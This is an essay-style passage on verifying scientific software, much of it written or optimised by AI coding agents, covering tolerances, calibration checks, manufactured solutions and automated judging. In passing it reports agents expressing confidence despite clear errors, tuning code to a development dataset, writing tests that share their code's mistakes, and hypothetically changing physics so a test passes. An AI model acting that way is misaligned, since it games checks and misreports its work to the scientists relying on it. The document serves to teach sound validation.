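The sampled settings should also include points on either side of an internal switch, where a program changes from one approximation to another. *Dark matter-baryons elastic coupling* (2026) notes that CLASS and CAMB make such switches during a calculation, whereas a newer solver, SymBoltz, uses the full equations throughout. The paper adds a hypothetical force between dark matter and ordinary matter to both CLASS and SymBoltz, and compares their results at several strengths of that force. The differences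 hardly changed with the strength, which suggested that they came from the two solvers rather than the new physics. With a very strong force they reached 2%, but only at small scales where such programs are known to be imprecise. Even a short sweep along one input can therefore help locate the source of a disagreement, as well as detect it.

### How much disagreement to accept

A single percentage rarely suits every output. The chemistry calculations described below include one for octatetraene, a chain-shaped molecule, which gives the strength with which it absorbs light at several energies. The strongest absorption has a value of 1.49. One of the weakest is 1.0496 × 10⁻⁶ in the original program and 1.0551 × 10⁻⁶ in an optimised version. That is a relative difference of 0.5%, but no chemist would care about it. The usual remedy is to combine two tolerances,

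|new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|,

where r is a relative tolerance and a is a small absolute one. With r = 0.1% and a = 10⁻⁷, this result passes, but a program that wrongly returned zero would still fail.

The tolerance should depend on how the result will be used. *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum* (2026) aims for accuracy settings in CAMB and CLASS that shift each estimated cosmological parameter by less than half its statistical uncertainty. With these settings, the two programs agree to within 0.5% down to angular scales of about half an arcminute. This is five times looser than the target for CLAX, but it is reasonable because the tolerance is based on what the data can detect.

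Tightening the tolerance can also reveal more mistakes than adding settings. Kelly, Gray and Shao (2011), in *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, compared random inputs with inputs designed by a tester. They concluded that random inputs were a viable way to find mistakes, but that reducing the tolerance had a much larger effect than running many more tests. In the formula above, f is the fraction of settings where the error exceeds the tolerance, so a looser tolerance makes f smaller. At a tolerance of 15%, f is zero for the small-angle pendulum program, so even a million random settings would not reveal its error.

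### Accepting an agent's changes on different cases

A comparison over several settings can also be used to decide which of an agent's edits to keep. Chow and Li (2026), in *Can AI Agents Reliably Optimize Computational Chemistry Codes?*, tried this with FermiLink, running mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. A worker agent edits a program to make it faster and tests the edits on a set of training cases. A separate controller agent then runs a different set of testing cases and keeps an edit only if the results are still correct and the program is faster by a minimum amount, usually 2%. This repeats for up to 50 rounds. Afterwards, Chow and Li ran the original and optimised programs on further systems.

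The further systems are the most informative of the three sets. The worker doesn't tune its edits on the testing cases, but the controller uses those cases dozens of times to choose which edits to keep, and that can favour edits that happen to suit them.

| Part of the program | How the testing cases differed from the training cases | Accuracy on further systems | Time on further systems |
|---|---|---|---|
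| Forces between water molecules (LAMMPS) | Number of processors and length of run | Identical trajectories | 19–22% less, but 1–2% more at constant pressure |
| Repulsion between electrons (PySCF) | Mostly different molecules | Same energies to eight decimals for ten molecules | 5–28% less |
| Excited states (PySCF) | Different molecules | Same energies to four decimals for 50 states | 84–94% less |

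LAMMPS, which simulates moving atoms, had the narrowest selection of cases. All five training and testing cases started from the same box of 13,824 water molecules at the same temperature and a fixed volume. Three GPT models improved the score, which is based on the time spent calculating forces, by 23–27% on the testing cases. Chow and Li then simulated DNA in water and a smaller box of pure water, both with a rigid model of the water molecule instead of the flexible one. Most of the gain carried over to these simulations at fixed volume.

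The speedup vanished at constant pressure. The DNA simulation's running time rose from 19,392 to 19,656 seconds, and the water simulation's rose from 5,514 to 5,650. The part of the calculation that handles long-range electrical forces had become 27% slower in the DNA simulation and 44% slower in the water simulation. No training or testing case had used constant pressure, and Chow and Li suggest including some. A 2% slowdown does little harm, but the controller would also have missed an edit that gave wrong forces at constant pressure. Only the comparison on further systems protected against that.

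In another task, the agents turned a simple single-core program into parallel versions for ordinary and graphics processors. The training cases had between 32 and 864 water molecules, and the testing cases had 64, 216 and 432, so every testing size lay inside the training range. With 432 molecules, the original program took 1,550 seconds and the graphics version took 0.46 seconds. Chow and Li then timed the graphics version with up to 32,768 molecules, but they ran the original only at the three testing sizes the controller had used. There are therefore no original results to compare with the graphics version's above 432 molecules.

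The last task had no reliable reference. Programs like PySCF search step by step for an arrangement of a molecule's electrons, and on difficult molecules the standard search methods may fail or reach different answers. The agents built a method that switches between them. On an iron compound, Fe(CO)₄(PH₃), it found a slightly lower energy than any of the three standard methods did. But according to a footnote in the supplement, the compound was also one of the testing cases, where it appears under another name, so the result doesn't show that the method works on a new molecule. Chow and Li caution that a lower energy need not mean a more accurate answer. A measure of electron spin that should equal 2 was 3.33 for the new solution and 2.37 for a solution with higher energy.

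### When the trusted program is wrong

Comparing a program with a reference at many settings can show only that the two agree. If an agent translates the reference line by line, it will copy the bugs too, and the two programs will match at every setting. CLAX's agent had access to the CLASS source code while it worked, so its tests could not have exposed a mistake copied from that code.

When the new program is independent of the reference, a fault in the reference makes the test fail. *A novel, fast, and accurate code for cosmological loop calculations* (2026) introduces neckar, which computes the same kinds of galaxy spectra as CLAX-PT. Its monopole and quadrupole match those of an established program, PyBird, to well below 0.1%, but the hexadecapoles differ by about 0.5%. The paper attributes this difference to PyBird, which cuts off a series at the fourth order although the sixth and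 eighth also contribute. Neckar would therefore have failed a test with a 0.1% tolerance because it is more accurate than the reference. An agent told to make the test pass could have cut off its own series at the fourth order too. That edit would be harder to catch than CLAX-PT's constant of 0.27, because the agent could justify it by pointing to the same cutoff in PyBird's code.

Deciding which program is wrong takes some work. *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* removes the differences between its own calculation and CLASS-PT one group at a time. It first gives both programs the same split between the smooth and wiggly parts of the spectrum, then the same approximations for the blurring, and finally corrects three further peculiarities of CLASS-PT. It also reruns CLASS-PT with 256 terms in its integrals instead of 512 to check the reference's own precision. A tester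 who does this learns the cause of each difference and doesn't have to widen the tolerance to cover them all.

Reference programs also can't run at some settings. CLASS has an input for the amount of massless neutrinos, and version 3.3.4 stops with an error if that input is negative, which can happen when a user lowers the total amount of radiation in the universe. *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum* disables the line that raises the error and checks the results against CAMB, which has no such limit. An automated sweep might skip settings where the reference crashes. If it then counted them as passes, the 3/n bound would be wrong, and the untested settings would lie in an unusual part of the parameter space, where faults are more likely.

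A second reference helps, as CAMB did here, but established programs can disagree more than one would hope. In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) gave the same data and settings to nine commercial seismic-processing packages. Independent teams had written the packages to the same or similar published specifications. The disagreement between them grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, and it wasn't random, so averaging the nine results would not have removed it. A developer who used one of the nine as the reference would have been testing for agreement with that package's errors.

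For some of the parameter space, there may be no trusted program to compare with. Spectroxide can model the release of photons as well as heat. The developers of an older program, CosmoTherm, have published tables of results for heat, but the only public references for photons are some plots and approximate formulas. Baker and colleagues consider the formulas unreliable for releases between redshifts of about 10,000 and 300,000, so users have to rely on the full solver there and have little to check it against. Claude Code wrote more than 950 automated tests for Spectroxide, but they missed several physics errors, including factors with the wrong dimensions, which the human physicists found.

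## A Bayesian sampler that passed on models whose parameters had equal spread

Some scientific programs use random numbers, so their results differ slightly on every run. Testers can't compare the output with a reference digit by digit, and usually compare averages instead. In one statistics package, code written by an AI agent passed such a comparison even though the code had two separate faults.

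*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes that package and seven other projects in which researchers used coding agents, mostly on genomics software. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the same title, five projects used only the company's own agent, Codex, and three combined it with Claude Code. The people who ran each project wrote their own account of it afterwards, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce every benchmark. The eight projects are also a selected group, so they can't show how often agents succeed.

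OpenAI's report calls validation the bottleneck, since writing the code had become quick but checking that it was right had not. Agents "often expressed confidence even when their work contained clear errors", and in seven of the eight projects people set the acceptance tests and judged the results. The exception was HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing. The agent built its own checks for that project, but the output was unusually easy to check because the faster program had to produce exactly the same bytes as the old one.

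Two projects show how a narrow test can mislead. rustar-aligner is a rewrite of STAR, a program that finds where RNA fragments belong in a genome. On 10,000 yeast fragments, it agreed with STAR more than 99.8% of the time on five output fields. When contributors ran it inside a full analysis pipeline, they found errors elsewhere in the output, including an offset of 33 that doubled the reported average quality. In the other project, an agent assigned to speed up the genome assembler hifiasm proposed early on fixing the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset. The version the contributor finally accepted cut running time by 25% on held-out synthetic data and 15% on human data.

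Of four more projects, one moved an immunology model to a new neural-network library, another modernised the packaging of a genetics library, a third merged fifteen quality-control tools into one, and the fourth moved the editing of synthetic genomes to graphics processors. The eighth project was bayesm.

### The rewrite of bayesm

Economists use the R package bayesm to estimate things like how much customers care about price, based on the products they choose. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package in Rust, a faster language, mostly by telling the agent to "continue". The rewrite took less than five hours of an engineer's time.

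A Bayesian model combines a prior with data to give a posterior, the distribution of plausible values for each parameter. Most models have no formula for the posterior, so a sampler draws thousands of values from it. The mean of these values is the estimate, and their standard deviation, here called the width, is the uncertainty. Bai and Ho accepted the new code if the two programs' means differed by at most 0.25 times the width.

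The basic rewrite met that standard. On a dataset of 332 people choosing between digital cameras, it ran 2.7 times as fast as the original on one thread and 9.5 times as fast on eight. The largest gap on one thread was 0.237, close to the limit. It had been 0.177 in a run half as long, although random error should shrink in a longer run. The increase may be noise. If each run held only as much information as a couple of hundred independent draws, a gap of 0.237 in the worst parameter would not be surprising. On eight threads the largest gap was 0.049.

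The agent then added features that the original package lacks, and neither extension was correct on the first pass.

### Steps of the wrong size

One of the two extensions was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a ball rolling over a landscape that is lowest where the parameters are most plausible. The program gives the ball a random push, follows it for a number of small steps, and usually takes its final position as the next draw. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of HMC that sets the number of steps automatically.

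The sampler needs larger steps for parameters with wider posteriors, so during warm-up it estimates each parameter's posterior variance, σ², and stores it in the inverse mass matrix. In the agent's code, the function that should have returned σ² returned 1/σ².

In the standard form of the algorithm, a parameter with scale s moves by about ε√s per step, where ε is a step size shared by all parameters. With the correct scale, s = σ², where σ is the parameter's width, the movement is εσ, which is the same fraction of every parameter's width. With the mistaken scale, s = 1/σ², the movement is ε/σ, or a fraction ε/σ² of the width. If all the widths are equal, this fraction is also the same for every parameter, and the sampler cancels the mistake when it automatically tunes ε.

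With unequal widths, no single ε can do so. The narrowest parameter limits how large ε can be, and a wider one then needs many more steps to cross its posterior:

| Scale used for each parameter | Relative number of steps for the narrowest parameter | For one nine times wider |
|---|---|---|
| σ² (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (widths ignored) | 1 | 9 |
| 1/σ² (the agent's code) | 1 | 81 |

Bai and Ho first tested the new samplers on simulated choice models with four and eight coefficients of similar spread. They used two measures to check convergence. R̂, which compares the variation between separate runs with the variation within them, had to be below 1.01. Effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry the same information, had to exceed 400. The choice models passed easily. Bai and Ho then tried a negative-binomial model, which describes counts. The parameter that governs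 how widely the counts vary had about nine times the spread of the other parameters.

| Model | Sampler | R̂ before | Effective sample size before | R̂ after | Effective sample size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, four coefficients | NUTS | 1.001 | 5,123 | 1.001 | 6,050 |
| Choice, four coefficients | HMC | 1.002 | 2,312 | 1.002 | 1,851 |
| Choice, eight coefficients | NUTS | 1.002 | 5,201 | 1.001 | 6,157 |
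| Choice, eight coefficients | HMC | 1.001 | 5,715 | 1.001 | 5,826 |
| Negative binomial | NUTS | 1.018 | 224 | 1.001 | 10,793 |

The figures are for the worst parameter in each model. Li and colleagues say the repair lowered the negative-binomial model's R̂ from 1.071 to 1.001, but the 1.071 comes from a shorter diagnostic run of 4,000 draws, so 1.018 is the fairer starting point.

To find the cause, Bai and Ho plotted the learned scales against the true variances, and every point lay on the line for 1/σ². They also set all the scales to 1. The sampler could then take steps about 30 times as large, and its effective sample size over 4,000 draws rose from 24 to 368. Setting the scales equal is a limiting-case probe, like the one that exposed the constant in CLAX-PT. Hoffman (2013), in *diagonal adaptation failing*, had already reported the same comparison for Stan, a widely used sampling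 program, on a simple regression. Seven of 16 runs had an effective sample size below 10 with learned scales, against one of 16 with equal scales.

HMC also failed on the negative-binomial model, but with an effective sample size of about 3.6 times the number of draws. *We were measuring the speed of Stan incorrectly* (2018) explains that the effective sample size can legitimately exceed the number of draws when successive draws land on opposite sides of the mean, because their errors cancel. The formula divides the number of draws by 1 + 2Σρₘ, where ρₘ is the correlation between draws m steps apart. If that correlation is −0.57 for neighbouring draws and decays geometrically, the result is about 3.6 times the number of draws.

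The cancellation helps with the mean but much less with the extremes. Even after the repair, HMC's draws on this model alternated. Bai and Ho capped HMC's effective sample size at the 64,000 draws taken and credited it with 5.2 times the original sampler's rate. In the tails, HMC's effective sample size was only 987, against 2,776 for the original sampler, so its advantage applies to the middle of the distribution and not to estimates such as the ends of a 95% interval.

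Inverted scales make HMC slow, but given enough draws it would still reach the right posterior, so comparing means on a model that had converged could never have revealed the error. Changing the units would have revealed it with little effort. If one price in the four-coefficient model had been in cents instead of dollars, with its prior adjusted to match, its coefficient's posterior would have been 100 times narrower and the sampler would have had trouble converging.

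### Simulation-based calibration

The second fault did bias the results, and Bai and Ho found it with simulation-based calibration. The method starts from the idea that a tester who simulates the data knows the true parameter values. A single simulation isn't enough, however. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give an example in which the prior for a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and one measurement of it has an error of variance 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, which puts the truth 1.5 standard deviations away. A program that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gets the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24, so the truth is less than half a standard deviation away and the faulty program seems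 to do better. (Talts and colleagues print the posterior variances, 0.5 and 5, as standard deviations, but the argument survives the correction.)

They therefore repeat the exercise many times:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset and keep L draws, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value. This count, between 0 and L, is the rank.
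5. Repeat for N datasets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

For a correct sampler, the histogram is flat apart from random variation. Let θ be the true value and y the data. Steps 1 and 2 produce the pair with probability p(θ)p(y|θ), which by Bayes' rule equals p(y)p(θ|y). Drawing the data first and then drawing θ from the posterior for those data would therefore give pairs with the same distribution. So for any given dataset, the true value and the sampler's L draws are L + 1 independent draws from the same posterior. The true value is equally likely to have any rank among them, so each rank has probability 1/(L + 1). This holds for every dataset, and therefore for all of them together.

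The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong with the sampler. If the draws tend to be too high, low ranks are too common and the histogram tilts. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls near or beyond the edge of the draws too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. For example, if a sampler gives normal posteriors with the right mean but half the right width, the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain 26% of the cases instead of 10%. A comparison of means would not detect this error. *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) uses simulation-based calibration for this reason, since a posterior mean or median is only a point estimate.

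Automated pipelines don't always test this thoroughly. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes samplers. The system compiles each sampler, applies more than twenty checks for common coding mistakes, then runs it on one simulated dataset and checks R̂, effective sample size and some properties of the posterior. This could catch inverted scales if the model's parameters had unequal spread, but one dataset is poor evidence of whether a converged sampler is biased.

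### A biased covariance

The choice models give each person their own preferences. They estimate the average preference and a set of covariances, which describe how preferences vary and go together across people. Bai and Ho had compared the averages and found that NUTS was within 0.1 posterior standard deviations of the original sampler. When they ran simulation-based calibration, the rank histogram for one covariance parameter was tilted. The agent's code had a mistake in how it constructed the path NUTS follows. Li and colleagues don't say what the mistake was or how large the bias was, but after the correction the ranks were consistent with a flat histogram.

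Human experts have also got this part of NUTS wrong. The notice *Stan 2.10 through 2.13 have broken samplers* reports that Stan's developers changed how the program picks a point along the path, and released several versions that slightly underestimated posterior variance. They had already fixed one major bug in version 2.10, but the bias remained.

Bai and Ho then ran 500 to 1,000 replications for each corrected model and found no significant departure from uniform ranks. The strength of this evidence depends on how small an error the test can detect. For normal posteriors, a constant shift of δ standard deviations moves the average rank, as a fraction of L, from 0.5 to Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Over N replications, the standard error of that average is 0.289/√N. The average must move by about 2.8 standard errors for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting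 the shift at the 5% significance level. A similar calculation for widths uses the ranks' distance from the middle.

| Replications | Smallest shift likely to show (posterior standard deviations) | Smallest narrowing likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 23% |
| 500 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 2.5% |

A test with 500 replications is therefore stricter than the 0.25 tolerance on means, but a sampler whose posteriors are 5% too narrow would probably still pass. These figures also assume a test designed to detect one particular error, and someone looking at a histogram would be less likely to notice it.

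Another weakness of the published histograms for the corrected samplers is that each pools the ranks of all the parameters checked. If one parameter in ten is biased, pooling reduces its tilt to a tenth, and opposite tilts in two parameters cancel. A separate histogram for each parameter would have been more convincing.

### A constant in place of a rule

The other extension added HART, a method that uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from characteristics such as age or income. A separate R package already did this, so Bai and Ho could compare the two on the package's example, a bank's data on 946 people with 14 coefficients each.

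The predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's predictions. But for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average across people differed from the original's by more than the 0.25 tolerance. The largest reported difference was 1.20 standard deviations, for a preference about out-of-state banks.

A correlation is a poor test here because an overall shift or change of scale doesn't affect it. It also covers all the coefficients at once, so a program can score high mostly by separating the large coefficients from the small ones. Independent errors with 14% of the spread of the predictions would still leave a correlation of 0.99.

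The fault was in the program's shrinkage, which is how strongly it pulls the trees' effects towards zero. In the original, the shrinkage for each coefficient depends on the covariance matrix that the model is estimating, so it adapts to that coefficient's scale. The agent had replaced this rule with one fixed number. When Bai and Ho tried tighter and looser values, the share of variation in the out-of-state preference that the model explained went from 0.063 to 0.152 to 0.272, compared with 0.214 in the original. A value in between would presumably have matched the original on this coefficient, just as α = 0.27 matched CLASS-PT at one cosmology, but no single number suits coefficients with different scales. Doubling the number of trees to 60 didn't help either.

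The corrected version restores the rule. As evidence, Li and colleagues report that changing the old constant no longer affects the result. This shows that the code no longer depends on the constant, but not that the new rule matches the original. A new count of the coefficients outside the tolerance would have settled that, but they don't give one.

Simulation-based calibration might not have found this fault, because it compares a sampler with the program that simulates the data. It clearly shows a mismatch between the two. When Talts and colleagues simulated data with a wide prior and fitted them with a narrow one, the rank histogram had a strong U shape. But if the agent had written the fixed constant into both programs, the ranks would have been uniform, because the sampler would have been correct for the wrong model. The comparison with the original HART could catch this, and calibration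 could catch a biased covariance that the comparison of means had missed.

### Choosing what to rank

A sampler can pass simulation-based calibration without using the data. If it returns draws from the prior, the true value's rank among those draws is uniform, because the true value also came from the prior.

In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) close this gap by ranking the joint likelihood as well as the parameters. The joint likelihood is the probability of the whole dataset given the parameters. True values usually fit the simulated data much better than random draws from the prior do, so a sampler that ignores the data fails the test after a handful of simulations. The test also catches a sampler that gets each parameter right separately but misses the correlation between them.

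Smaller omissions are harder to find. When a sampler ignored one data point out of three, ranking the joint likelihood revealed the error reliably after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one point out of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations. Ranking the likelihood of the missing point alone showed the problem fairly quickly, but a tester would think to do this only if they already suspected an indexing error.

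The joint likelihood can also be the wrong quantity to rank. Modrák and colleagues tested a model adapted from a discussion among Stan users, in which a formula had an exponent of K − 1 instead of K. The results were only slightly off, so an informal look would probably have missed the error. Ranking the first parameter or the prior density revealed it quickly, while ranking the likelihood of the data took longer. They advise ranking every parameter, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the application. Ranking many more produces more false alarms.

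Another option is to test all the parameters together. *Is cosmic birefringence due to dark energy or dark matter?* (2026) supplements the ranks with a test of how often regions of the joint posterior contain the true values. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the simulations to correct errors as well as detect them, by adjusting a sampler's intervals until they are roughly calibrated. That suits an approximation with a known weakness, but if the cause is a coding mistake, it is better to fix the code.

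### Faults that disappear in the average

Simulation-based calibration draws its settings from the prior. Like a randomly sampled parameter sweep, it can therefore miss a fault in a small region. Errors in opposite directions in two regions can also cancel.

In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a model of 50 groups and five observations per group. The model can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways. One is hard to sample when the groups are nearly alike and the data are noisy, and the other when the groups differ a lot and the data are precise. Both versions passed a test with 500 simulations from the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues then repeated the test using one dataset of each kind. They drew parameter values from the posterior for that dataset, simulated new data from each, ran the sampler on the old and new data together, and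 ranked as before. On each dataset, one of the two versions now clearly failed. The sampler's ordinary convergence warnings would also have alerted a tester who read them, but they don't give the size or direction of the bias.

Real data may also lie where the prior puts almost no weight. Talts and colleagues checked INLA, a fast approximate method, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. After 1,000 replications the histogram looked fine, but a more sensitive plot showed a small bias. They considered the method good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for Australia, where it was 0.1%. Under their prior, only about one or two simulations in a thousand fall at or below Australia's level.

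A pass therefore applies only to the combination of prior, model and sampler that was tested. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which fits a statistical model to the decisions of language models, reuses one fitted study's calibration result for another to avoid a second run. The paper describes this as only an approximation, because the two language models' assessments produce different inputs. Reusing a result would also have been risky with bayesm, because a pass on the choice models would not have shown whether the negative-binomial model would pass.

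Testing takes a lot of computing time because every replication is a complete fit. The Rust version takes 63 seconds on one thread to fit the camera data with 100,000 draws, so 1,000 fits of that size would take nearly 18 hours, against about 41 hours with the original package. The fits are independent and can run in parallel. Testing around the observed data can also be faster, because it avoids the strange datasets that a broad prior generates. For a model of lynx and hare populations, Säilynoja and colleagues needed 6.5 hours for 250 simulations from the prior, but only 2.5 hours for 500 around the data. The simulations from the prior also suggested a calibration problem that was absent around the data.

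## Equation solvers and the rate at which their errors should shrink

Many scientific programs solve differential equations, which describe how something like temperature or air pressure changes over space and time. They calculate values only at the points of a grid and at separate time steps, so their answers are slightly wrong even when the code contains no mistakes. Testers can use this error, because theory usually predicts how fast it should shrink as the grid gets finer. An error that shrinks more slowly suggests a mistake in the code.

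### Measuring the order of accuracy

The gap between a program's answer and the exact solution of its equations is the discretisation error. For a grid with spacing h, it is roughly

E(h) ≈ Chᵖ,

where C depends on the problem and p is the method's order of accuracy. With a second-order method, halving the spacing divides the error by four. To measure p, a tester who knows the exact solution runs the program on two grids and calculates

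p = log₂(E(h)/E(h/2)).

Suppose a second-order program has errors of 0.008, 0.002 and 0.0005 on three successive grids. Another version has a fault, such as a slightly wrong constant, that adds 0.001 to every answer.

| Spacing | Error of correct program | Observed order | Error of faulty program | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.008 | | 0.009 | |
| h/2 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0.003 | 1.58 |
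| h/4 | 0.0005 | 2.00 | 0.0015 | 1.00 |
| h/8 | 0.000125 | 2.00 | 0.001125 | 0.42 |

A test with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass both programs on every grid. The observed order reveals the fault because the discretisation error shrinks as the grid gets finer, while the constant error of 0.001 remains.

Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, reports that newcomers expect this kind of test to miss subtle mistakes, then complain that it is too sensitive. For example, a less accurate formula at a single boundary point may hardly change the size of the error, yet it can reduce the whole solution to first-order accuracy. The test can also raise a false alarm when a solver that approaches each answer by repeated correction, as many do, stops too early, because the leftover error lowers the observed order. The tester can check for this by having the solver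 make more corrections.

The test also needs a solution that uses every term in the equations. Roache criticises early accuracy claims for commercial fluid-flow programs because they relied on problems such as steady flow between parallel plates. The advection terms, which describe how a moving fluid carries its own momentum along, are zero in those problems, so a program could get them wrong and still converge perfectly.

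### When there is no exact solution

Testers can also estimate the order without knowing the exact answer, by using three grids. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the answers on the coarse, medium and fine grids, and each grid has half the spacing of the one before, then

p ≈ log₂((f₁ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₃)).

Richardson extrapolation then uses the same pattern to estimate what the program would return on an infinitely fine grid:

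f* ≈ f₃ + (f₃ − f₂)/(2ᵖ − 1).

This method estimates the numerical error in a given result well, but it doesn't show whether the program is solving the right equation. Suppose the true answer is 1 and the faulty program from the table gives 1.009, 1.003 and 1.0015. The differences between these answers are 0.006 and 0.0015, so the observed order is exactly 2. The extrapolated answer is 1.0015 − 0.0015/3 = 1.001. The program converges to this wrong value with no sign of a problem, because the fault adds the same 0.001 to every answer and cancels out of the differences.

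A solver can also converge at the expected rate to a wrong answer if its equation is missing a term. Suppose a program solves the small-angle pendulum equation step by step for a one-metre pendulum released at 1.5 radians. As the steps get smaller, the computed period approaches 2.01 seconds at the expected rate, but the true period is 2.33 seconds.

Comparing the result with another program's only partly solves the problem. The documentation for Nalu, a fluid-flow code, does not count comparisons between codes as rigorous verification, because the other code's answer has its own numerical errors. It recommends comparing with exact solutions instead, including ones the tester makes up.

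### Making up the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions starts with an answer and changes the equation to fit it. The pendulum shows how it works. The equation of motion is

θ″ + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle and θ″ its acceleration. For a pendulum 9.81 metres long, with g at 9.81 m/s², g/L is 1. Suppose the faulty program has θ where it should have sin θ.

1. Choose a solution, such as θ = A cos 2t. No free pendulum of this length could move like this, since even its fastest swing takes twice as long.
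2. Insert the solution into the correct equation. The acceleration is −4A cos 2t, so the left side comes to −4A cos 2t + sin(A cos 2t). Call this the source term, s(t).
3. Add s(t) to the right side of the equation in the program. A correct program now solves θ″ + sin θ = s(t), and the exact solution is A cos 2t.
4. Start the pendulum from rest at angle A and run the program until t = π/2 seconds, when the exact angle is −A. Repeat with smaller time steps and calculate the observed order.

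The motion doesn't have to be realistic because the test concerns only the mathematics. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which applies the method to a toolkit for simulating plasmas, makes the same point.

However, the fault grows with the square of the amplitude, relative to the size of the swing, because the two programs differ by θ − sin θ, which is about θ³/6. The next table shows the faulty program's errors, as percentages of A, when it uses a standard second-order formula for the acceleration. The observed order is in brackets.

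| Time steps | A = 0.01 radian | A = 0.1 radian | A = 1.5 radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.730% | 1.773% | 10.65% |
| 16 | 0.430% (2.01) | 0.472% (1.91) | 9.23% (0.21) |
| 32 | 0.108% (2.00) | 0.150% (1.65) | 8.88% (0.06) |
| 64 | 0.027% (1.98) | 0.070% (1.11) | 8.80% (0.01) |

At 0.01 radian, the faulty program looks like a perfect second-order solver. At 0.1 radian, a tester who stopped at 16 steps might well accept an order of 1.91. At 1.5 radians, the fault is obvious after one refinement.

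Some researchers made this mistake when they reported third-order accuracy for a method of solving the Euler equations of gas flow, although the method is second-order at best. Their test solutions were such small disturbances of a uniform flow that the equations behaved almost linearly, and the method is third-order for linear equations.

*Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) recommends smooth solutions whose derivatives are generally not zero, so that no term drops out of the equations. It uses manufactured solutions because the available exact solutions cover only a small part of its flow code's intended use. A manufactured solution can be chosen for any point in the parameter space, and Roache points out that one solution can also test several kinds of boundary condition.

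The source term has to come from the intended equation, not from the code. If an agent wrote the pendulum equation with θ instead of sin θ, it would calculate a source of −3A cos 2t, and the faulty program would pass at every amplitude. Hamdi and colleagues found agents whose tests shared an error with their code in this way. It is safer to have someone else supply the published equation and let algebra software work out the source. Roache recommends using such software anyway because the expressions soon become too long to handle easily by hand. Roache and Steinberg used the method in 1984 on a program with about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, which nobody could realistically have checked by reading.

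### What planted mistakes revealed

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a 2000 report by Salari and Knupp at Sandia National Laboratories, describes blind tests of the method on programs containing coding mistakes. They concluded that the method can identify any mistake that affects the order of accuracy. This depends on the manufactured solution reaching the faulty code, and it leaves out mistakes that don't change the order.

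Some of those other mistakes don't affect the answer. Roache gives the example of an error in a repeated-correction routine that makes it take more rounds to reach the right result. A mistake can also enlarge C without changing p, so that the program needs a much finer grid than it should. A tester who looks only at the order will miss this. Comparing the size of the error with that of another second-order program may reveal it.

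*Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) describes four errors deliberately planted in a code that calculates how electromagnetic waves interact with a surface. One increased the weights in the numerical integration by 1%, so the integrals no longer converged to the right values. Another let the program converge to the right answer, but only at first order. A single comparison on a fine grid might have missed this second error, but the slow convergence revealed it.

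A tester can insert the exact solution into the discretised equations and measure how far they are from balancing. This is quicker than solving the equations, but *Code Verification for Practically Singular Equations* (2022) shows that it misses some coding errors when the equations are singular, meaning they have no unique solution. It works better to solve the equations, choose the best of the possible solutions and measure its error.

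### An agent that judges simulations

Most scientists who ask an AI agent for a simulation won't test it against a manufactured solution, so several groups have tried to automate the checking. Yang (2026) describes a three-agent system in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*. The first agent turns a plain-language request into a specification of the equations, boundary and initial conditions, desired outputs and tolerance. The Judge Agent checks this specification, and a third agent writes and runs the solver.

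Before the run, the Judge checks that the units agree, the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, and the problem has a single stable solution. It also checks that the proposed numerical method should converge and that the available computing resources are sufficient. It can return the plan up to three times. After the run, it checks the result for violations of conservation laws, broken symmetries and impossible values such as negative concentrations.

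Some mistakes are easy to catch this way. In simulations of burning methane, some reactions run about ten billion times faster than others, so simple time-stepping methods need impractically small steps. When the system used GPT-4 Turbo, the first agent chose such a method and the Judge rejected it. The next attempt used a suitable method with too loose an accuracy setting, and its result was off by 18%, outside the 10% limit.

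The Judge's listed checks do not include running the solver on finer grids to measure its order. The Judge establishes that the planned method should converge, but the code may implement it incorrectly. The audit then has to catch the mistake, which it can do only if the wrong answer violates one of the properties it checks.

Yang counts a result as a silent failure when it looks plausible and the system gives no warning, but it differs from an expert's solution by more than the tolerance. The count covers 134 cases: 12 problems that Yang used to develop the checks, 72 tasks from outside scientists and 50 inputs that Yang designed to provoke failures.

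| System | Silent failures in 134 cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No Judge | 56 | 42% |
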